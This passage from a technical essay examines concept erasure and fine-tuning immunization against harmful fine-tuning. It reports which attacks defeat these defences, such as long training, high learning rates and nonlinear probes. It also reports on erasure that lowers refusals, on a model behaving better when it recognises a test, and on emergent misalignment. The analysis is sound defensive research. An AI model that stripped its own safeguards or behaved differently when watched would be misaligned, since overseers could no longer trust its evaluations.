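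Whether this is possible depends on how the two datasets vary. Suppose the inputs are two uncorrelated numbers with mean zero. Their variances are 4 and 1 in the permitted data and 1 and 4 in the harmful data, so κ is 4 for both tasks. A model that halves the first number makes both variances 1 in the permitted data, which lowers κ to 1. In the harmful data, the variances become 1/4 and 4, which raises κ to 16. If the two datasets had the same variances, any change to the features would affect both tasks equally.

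The general limit follows from comparing the variances of the two datasets along every direction. Let ρ be the largest ratio of harmful to permitted variance, divided by the smallest. For any invertible linear map,

$$\kappa_{\text{harmful}} \le \rho\,\kappa_{\text{permitted}}$$

In the example the ratios are 1/4 and 4, so ρ is 16 and the model reaches the limit. Zheng's team instead describe the obstacle as alignment between the main directions in which the two datasets vary. But aligned datasets can still allow some immunization. Suppose the two coordinates have variances of 100 and 1 in the permitted data and 4 and 1 in the harmful data. Dividing the first coordinate by 10 divides its variance by 100, which lowers κ from 100 to 1 for the permitted task and raises it from 4 to 25 for the harmful one.

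Their algorithm adds two penalties to ordinary training, one to raise κ for the harmful task and one to lower it for the permitted task. They prove that each penalty moves κ in the right direction when applied alone with small enough steps, but they don't prove that the two work when combined. In a test on house data, the algorithm multiplied κ by 18.9 for the harmful task, predicting sale prices, and by 0.053 for the permitted task, predicting lot sizes.

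The proofs do not cover deep networks, where the effects were smaller. The experiments used harmless tasks in place of harmful ones: recognising car models and guessing the country where a photograph was taken. κ rose by factors of 2.4 and 3.3 on ResNet18, an older image network, and by 7.9 and 20.9 on a vision transformer. ResNet18's accuracy on its original task fell from 68.2% to between 62.4% and 65.0%, while the transformer's rose slightly.

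This guarantee covers a very limited class of attackers. It assumes the attacker uses plain gradient descent, although least-squares problems can also be solved exactly with a formula, and it does not cover attackers who fine-tune the whole network. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the convergence bound is only an upper bound, so a large κ does not ensure slow training even with gradient descent. In the two-weight example, an attacker who only needs to change w₁ finishes in one step, however large κ is.

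Nguyen's team prove bounds that also depend on the size of the gradients. Under their assumptions, which include a strongly convex loss, training on harmful data stays slow if κ is large and the gradients remain small. Their method, BECON, therefore trains a language model to have small gradients on harmful examples as well as a large κ. To see which part matters more, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful. After fine-tuning, a model with no defence gave harmful answers to 23.9% of malicious prompts. Raising κ alone reduced this to 20.1%, shrinking the gradients alone reduced it to 10.4%, and doing both reduced it to 3.7%.

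When all the training examples were harmful, BECON delayed the attack but did not stop it. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers, with two earlier defences for comparison:

| Passes through the harmful data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 50.6 | 16.3 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

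BECON also failed at high learning rates. This fits the reason Rosati's team doubts that flattening the loss can work, which is that a flat loss lets the attacker take larger steps. BECON lowered scores on two of four general benchmarks by about four percentage points.

### Accidents and attacks

Rosati and colleagues recommend SpecDef only for safety, where nobody is trying to defeat the defence, and not for security, where somebody is. In their view, the limit theorem rules out slower convergence as a route to security. Slower convergence may deter people with little skill or money, but not a state that wants help with weapons.

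Making an openly released model harder to attack also protects it less than it seems to, because only one attacker has to succeed. That person can then publish the restored model for everyone else to download.

People who fine-tune a model for ordinary purposes can accidentally remove its safeguards. When O'Brien's team fine-tuned their models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, the protection from circuit breaking soon disappeared, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. Kodama's networks recovered an erased clause from examples of other clauses, which suggests how unrelated training can undo a safeguard.

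SpecDef would prevent such accidents, since an ordinary user's training run would fail before it could remove anything. But the user also couldn't adapt the model to their own task, so SpecDef suits models that people are meant to use as they are. Rosati's team hope that later versions can block only some kinds of training, as immunization tries to do.

In a third situation, a company fine-tunes a model for a customer who may be hostile. The customer chooses only the training examples. The company controls the weights, the learning rate and the number of steps, so the customer can't use the long training or high learning rates that defeated BECON above. Nguyen's team tested this with three language models and three ordinary tasks, again making 20% of the examples harmful. After fine-tuning, 2.5% to 16.2% of answers to malicious prompts were harmful with BECON, compared with 14.5% to 40.8%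 without a defence. Accuracy on the customer's task was at least as good with BECON in every case.

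## When is protection against a limited class enough?

Several other fields rely on guarantees that cover only some adversaries. These examples show what makes such a guarantee useful and what to check before relying on linear erasure.

### Guarantees in other fields

Encryption is meant to protect a message from anyone with realistic computing power, whatever method they use. At a billion billion guesses per second, trying every possible 128-bit key would take about ten trillion years. But nobody has proved that a much faster method doesn't exist, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open problem. Cryptographers therefore assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, and prove that their schemes are secure if so. If somebody finds a fast way to solve one of these problems, the proof is still correct but the messages are no longer safe.

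Some proofs of protection against weaker adversaries need no such assumption. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a much longer string of bits that adversaries in a given class can hardly distinguish from a truly random string. In 1991 Noam Nisan built one for constant-depth circuits, which have a fixed number of layers of simple logic gates however long their input is. These circuits cannot compute the parity of a long string (whether it contains an even or odd number of 1s) unless they have an enormous number of gates. Each output bit of Nisan's generator is the parity of some of the seed bits.

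An adversary that can calculate parities can easily distinguish the generator's output from random bits. In a simplified case, three of the output bits are the parities of seed bits a and b, b and c, and a and c. Each seed bit appears in two of these parities, so the three output bits always contain an even number of 1s, whereas three random bits do so half the time. The four-point example is also a parity problem, since Z depends on whether the number of minus signs is even.

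A pseudorandom generator that works only against shallow circuits is still useful, because the "adversary" is often a circuit that somebody wants to run. A shallow circuit produces almost the same results with the generator's output as with random bits, and its depth is fixed, so it can't gain the extra layers it would need to detect the difference.

Randomized smoothing limits what adversaries may change rather than how much they may compute. An attacker can often fool an image classifier by altering a photograph too slightly for people to notice. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, studied a classifier that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, runs an ordinary classifier on each copy and returns the most common answer. Suppose the most common answer has a probability of at least p_A, and every other answer has a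 probability of at most p_B. They proved that no change to the image of length less than R can alter the result, where

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

For example, suppose σ is 0.5 and the ordinary classifier answers "dog" for 90% of the noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R is about 0.64. On a pixel scale of 0 to 255, an attacker could change one pixel by 163, or 1,000 pixels by about 5 each, without affecting the answer.

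The proof finds the worst case. Changing the image by δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all classifiers that label 90% of the original cloud "dog", the one that loses most from this shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its share of "dog" labels falls to Φ(1.28 − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half until ‖δ‖ reaches 0.64. For any larger change, some classifier with the same percentages on the original cloud gives a different answer, so improving the formula requires knowing more about the classifier.

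In practice, one has to estimate the percentages from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong. Noise also reduces accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one smoothed classifier correctly labelled 67% of unaltered images and provably labelled 49% correctly after any change of length up to 0.5. Certifying changes of length up to 3 required four times as much noise, and the classifier then correctly labelled 44% of unaltered images and provably labelled 12% correctly after any such change.

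Differential privacy covers every adversary. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of outputs S,

$$P(M(D) \in S) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P(M(D') \in S)$$

Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients who have had a chest tube. With ε = 0.1, the standard method adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 14. The published count then can't change an observer's odds that a given patient is in the data by more than a factor of e^0.1, or about 1.11, whatever the observer knows or can compute. Noise of that size is about 1% of a count of 1,400, but it is larger than a count of 10.

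Differential privacy and concept erasure protect different things. As He and colleagues note, differential privacy permits inferences about a person that follow from facts about the population, such as that many patients with a collapsed lung have a chest tube. To hide the tube in each patient's released representation, the hospital could use a version of differential privacy that makes any two patients' representations hard to tell apart. With ε = 1, nobody could guess an evenly split secret correctly more than e/(1 + e) ≈ 73% of the time. But the same limit would apply to an evenly split diagnosis, because the noise hides everything about a patient equally. Linear erasure removes one concept and leaves most other information alone, but it protects against far fewer adversaries.

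### Three tests

These comparisons suggest three questions to ask about a limited guarantee:

- Did the situation determine the class of adversaries, or did somebody choose it because it made the proof easier?
- How much would it cost an adversary to leave the class?
- Does the guarantee survive later processing?

| Guarantee | Adversaries it covers | What defeats it | Later processing it survives |
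|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Anyone with realistic computing power | A much faster algorithm | Any feasible processing |
| Generator for shallow circuits | Circuits of a fixed depth | A parity calculation | Shallow processing within that depth |
| Randomized smoothing | Anyone who changes the image by less than R | A larger change | Any processing of the answer |
| Differential privacy | Everyone | Nothing within its definition | Any processing |
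| Linear erasure | Linear predictors | A small neural network | Affine processing |

The first question is the hardest for smoothing. An attacker who wants to get a forbidden photograph past a filter can crop it, rotate it or use a different photograph, so they don't have to make a small change. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) therefore calls small perturbations a "toy game", useful for basic research but not a model of real security. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) likewise finds that the security case for this game is much weaker than for games with other possible rules.

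Researchers chose the linear class partly for convenience. *LEACE* gives "simplicity and tractability" as the reason for its focus, and Holstege and colleagues describe linear classifiers as a more tractable target. Both papers also cite evidence that models encode concepts linearly. But some uses of erasure do involve only a linear reader.

### A known linear reader

Suppose a political scientist wants to group senators' tweets and summaries of congressional bills by topic. A common approach is to represent each text as a vector and group similar vectors. But the vectors also encode where each text came from, so the groups may separate tweets from bills instead of separating topics. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (Fan, Sachan and colleagues, 2025) used LEACE to remove each text's source or language from its vector.

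They measured the similarity of two texts by the dot product of their vectors. For two texts picked independently, the average similarity is the dot product of their groups' average vectors. If German texts average (1, 0) and French texts average (−1, 0), the average similarity is 1 between two German texts and −1 between a German and a French text, whatever the texts are about. LEACE makes the group averages equal, so average similarity no longer depends on language.

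In one multilingual search task, the share of texts whose match ranked first rose from 18% to 83%. When bill summaries and newspaper articles were grouped into 21 clusters, the share of texts that belonged to their cluster's most common topic rose with all ten embedding models tested, in one case from 38% to 55%. The gains were uneven, and one model barely improved on executive orders and newspaper articles. Performance on unrelated retrieval tasks did not fall.

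This use does well on all three tests. The similarity formula is fixed, it is not designed to recover the language, and no later layer processes the vectors before they are compared. Fan's team also fitted the eraser to the texts they wanted to compare, which avoids sampling error. The theorem does not cover the clustering step, which could still separate two sources with equal averages but different spreads, so the evidence for that step comes from the experiments.

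Knowing that the reader is linear is not enough if the user needs something other than equal averages. As the biographies showed, a linear profession classifier can still treat men and women in the same job differently after LEACE. Fan and colleagues point out a comparable risk when measuring similarity. If language and topic are related in the data, removing one distorts the other.

### Measuring what a model relies on

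When a researcher erases a concept to see whether a model relies on it, no adversary can adapt to the erasure, because the model's weights are fixed. But, as with concept scrubbing, the model's nonlinear later layers may already be able to recover the concept.

*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* erased galaxy size from a model's representations and found that, within one attention sub-layer of the edit, a linear probe could read the size almost as well as without the erasure. An attention sub-layer combines information from different parts of the input. The erasure guarantee covered only the average representation of each galaxy image, not the separate vectors for parts of the image. The paper leaves open whether the model rebuilt the erased signal or formed a different one.

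A change in behaviour can still be good evidence that a model uses a concept, provided the researcher can rule out general damage to the model. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) sets four conditions for concluding that a model uses a feature of a brain recording. A probe must be able to read the feature, erasing it must lower the model's accuracy, the drop must remain statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and it must exceed the drop from deleting random directions.

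Even then, the comparison can be hard to interpret. *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for methods of explaining a model's predictions, uses LEACE only on a disease-detection dataset, where a concept such as a symptom can be absent. The LEACE theorem does not require that the concept can be absent. But erasing a symptom makes it unreadable rather than absent, so the edited model's prediction may differ from the one it would make for a patient without the symptom.

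Safety researchers have used erasure to investigate why language models refuse requests. Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, collected 3,600 politically sensitive prompts and asked whether models refused them because of their political content. They fitted LEACE to 150 of these prompts and 150 prompts about other taboo subjects, then used it to erase the concept "political". The refusal rate fell from 63.1% to 14.9% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 21.0% to 9.4% in OLMo 7B, both small language models.

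The drop for Llama is large, but erasing politics may not explain all of it. The refusal rate leaves out irrelevant and nonsensical answers, so it does not show whether the edit made these more common. LlamaGuard 3, a model that flags unsafe text, stopped working altogether after the same erasure, which suggests the edit can do general damage. The 300 prompts are also far fewer than the 4,096 numbers in Llama's representations, so the theorem gives little assurance that the edit hides politics in the other prompts.

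Anthropic used a related technique to study whether Claude Opus 4.6 behaves well partly because it recognises when it is being tested. According to the model's system card, quoted in *avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering*, Anthropic suppressed internal representations of this awareness, and some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions. The experiment may have understated how much this awareness affects behaviour, because suppressing particular vectors does not guarantee that the model can't recognise a test in some other way. It may also have overstated the effect, if the suppression directly weakened the model's safeguards.

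A third experiment removed a set of directions during training. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad advice, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) looked for a structure behind this in a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family. It compared the model's representations of identical answers when the prompt described the speaker as reckless and as careful. The differences pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects.

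Deleting these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while deleting the same number of random directions did not change it. Adding the reckless direction to the original model raised the share to as much as 45.4%. These results are good evidence that the directions matter for misalignment in this model. In these runs, fine-tuning did not produce misalignment without these directions, though no theorem ruled that out.

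But the deletion also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it may have blocked all the bad advice rather than just its spread to other subjects. Three edits to the weights after training did not remove the misalignment, so the method looks more promising for preventing accidental misalignment than for removing it afterwards.

### Hiding a secret

Someone who wants the erased information has no reason to keep using linear probes. In He and colleagues' tests on photographs of celebrities, linear probes did little better than chance after LEACE, but small neural networks reached an average AUROC of 0.863 to 0.903.

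Honest users may lose more than attackers. The next table shows He's results for the chest X-rays, where the permitted task is to detect a collapsed lung and the secret is whether the patient has a chest tube. The last column uses the version of LEACE that equalises averages separately for each diagnosis. The attackers know the diagnosis, and the tube scores compare only patients with the same diagnosis.

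| AUROC | No edit | LEACE | LEACE within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Chest tube, linear or neural attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made linear attackers much worse at finding the secret, but it also made honest users' linear models much worse at the permitted task. Neural networks lost little accuracy on the permitted task and could still find the secret fairly well.

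The loss for linear models has the same cause as the reversed gap between female and male nurses in the earlier example. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of the others. LEACE cancels the resulting difference in average scores, which makes treated lungs look healthier than they are. If the scores follow bell curves and the diagnosis is equally easy to detect with and without a tube, the AUROC for telling a treated collapsed lung from an image with neither condition becomes

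$$\Phi\big((1-\beta)\,\Phi^{-1}(a)\big)$$

where a is the AUROC among images with the same tube status, and β is the difference between the two shares, here 0.77. Before the edit, a was 0.886 for images without a tube, which gives a prediction of 0.61. The measured value was also 0.61, down from 0.95. A fuller version of the formula overestimated the total loss from comparisons between images with and without a tube, at 0.146 rather than 0.128. But a hospital can make this estimate before it edits anything.

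An example with invented figures shows how much depends on whether attackers adapt. Suppose erasure cuts the accuracy of linear probes from 90% to 50%, which is chance, and that of nonlinear probes from 90% to 70%. If 80% of adversaries use linear probes, their average accuracy is

$$0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 54\%$$

If they all switch to nonlinear probes, it is 70%. The erasure therefore reduces their advantage over chance from 40 percentage points to 4 if nobody switches, but only to 20 if everybody does.

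The 54% figure is reasonable if people chose linear models for reasons unrelated to the secret, as most ordinary users of shared representations do. But attackers would switch to nonlinear models if it paid. Suppose an attacker wants to identify the secret for 10,000 people, and training a nonlinear probe costs an extra $20. Switching gives 2,000 more correct answers, so it is worthwhile if each is worth more than a cent. A defender who estimated the 80% share by observing attackers before the erasure would therefore rely on a figure that the erasure is likely to change.

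He and colleagues advise data owners to "treat linear guarantees as linear". For owners concerned about nonlinear attackers, they recommend nonlinear erasure within each diagnosis, or protection that does not depend on the representation, such as limits on who can obtain it and agreements on how recipients may use it. They did not test nonlinear erasure within diagnoses.

### Building on a proof without overrating it

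Other researchers can build on a proof with a clear scope. Without one, the evidence for a defence is that known attacks have failed, and Cohen and colleagues note that stronger attacks later broke many such defences against altered images. For smoothing, by contrast, one team proved a first guarantee with inequalities from differential privacy, a second proved a stronger one, and Cohen's team then found the largest radius that can be proved from the classifier's percentages. Each guarantee remained valid after the next one improved on it.

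LEACE has been useful in the same way. To hide chest tubes within each diagnosis, He's team defined a concept made of two numbers, one for each diagnosis. For patients with that diagnosis, the number is the tube label minus its average in that group. For everyone else, it is zero. Applying LEACE to this pair gives the smallest affine edit that makes the averages for patients with and without tubes equal within both groups, so the team did not need a new optimality proof.

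But a proof can make people overconfident, especially if they test only what it already guarantees, as when they try a linear probe on the data used to fit LEACE. A second common check compares the attack with what an attacker could infer from the diagnosis alone. On the X-rays, the diagnosis gives an AUROC of 0.886 for the tube, while an attack on the edited representations of new patients reached only 0.804. Both checks can miss what the representations reveal beyond the diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, an attacker still reached 0.771.

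People can also describe a result more broadly than it justifies. Yadav and colleagues write that if a probe can't detect political content better than chance after LEACE, this indicates that the model lacks detectable political preferences. But linear guardedness concerns only what linear predictors can recover, so a model could meet this condition and still have strong political preferences.

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* suggests presenting defences against small perturbations as contributions to machine learning rather than to security, and basing security claims on realistic threats. By that standard, LEACE is a well-understood tool for editing representations. Anyone who claims that it protects a secret would have to explain why an attacker could not train a small neural network to recover it.
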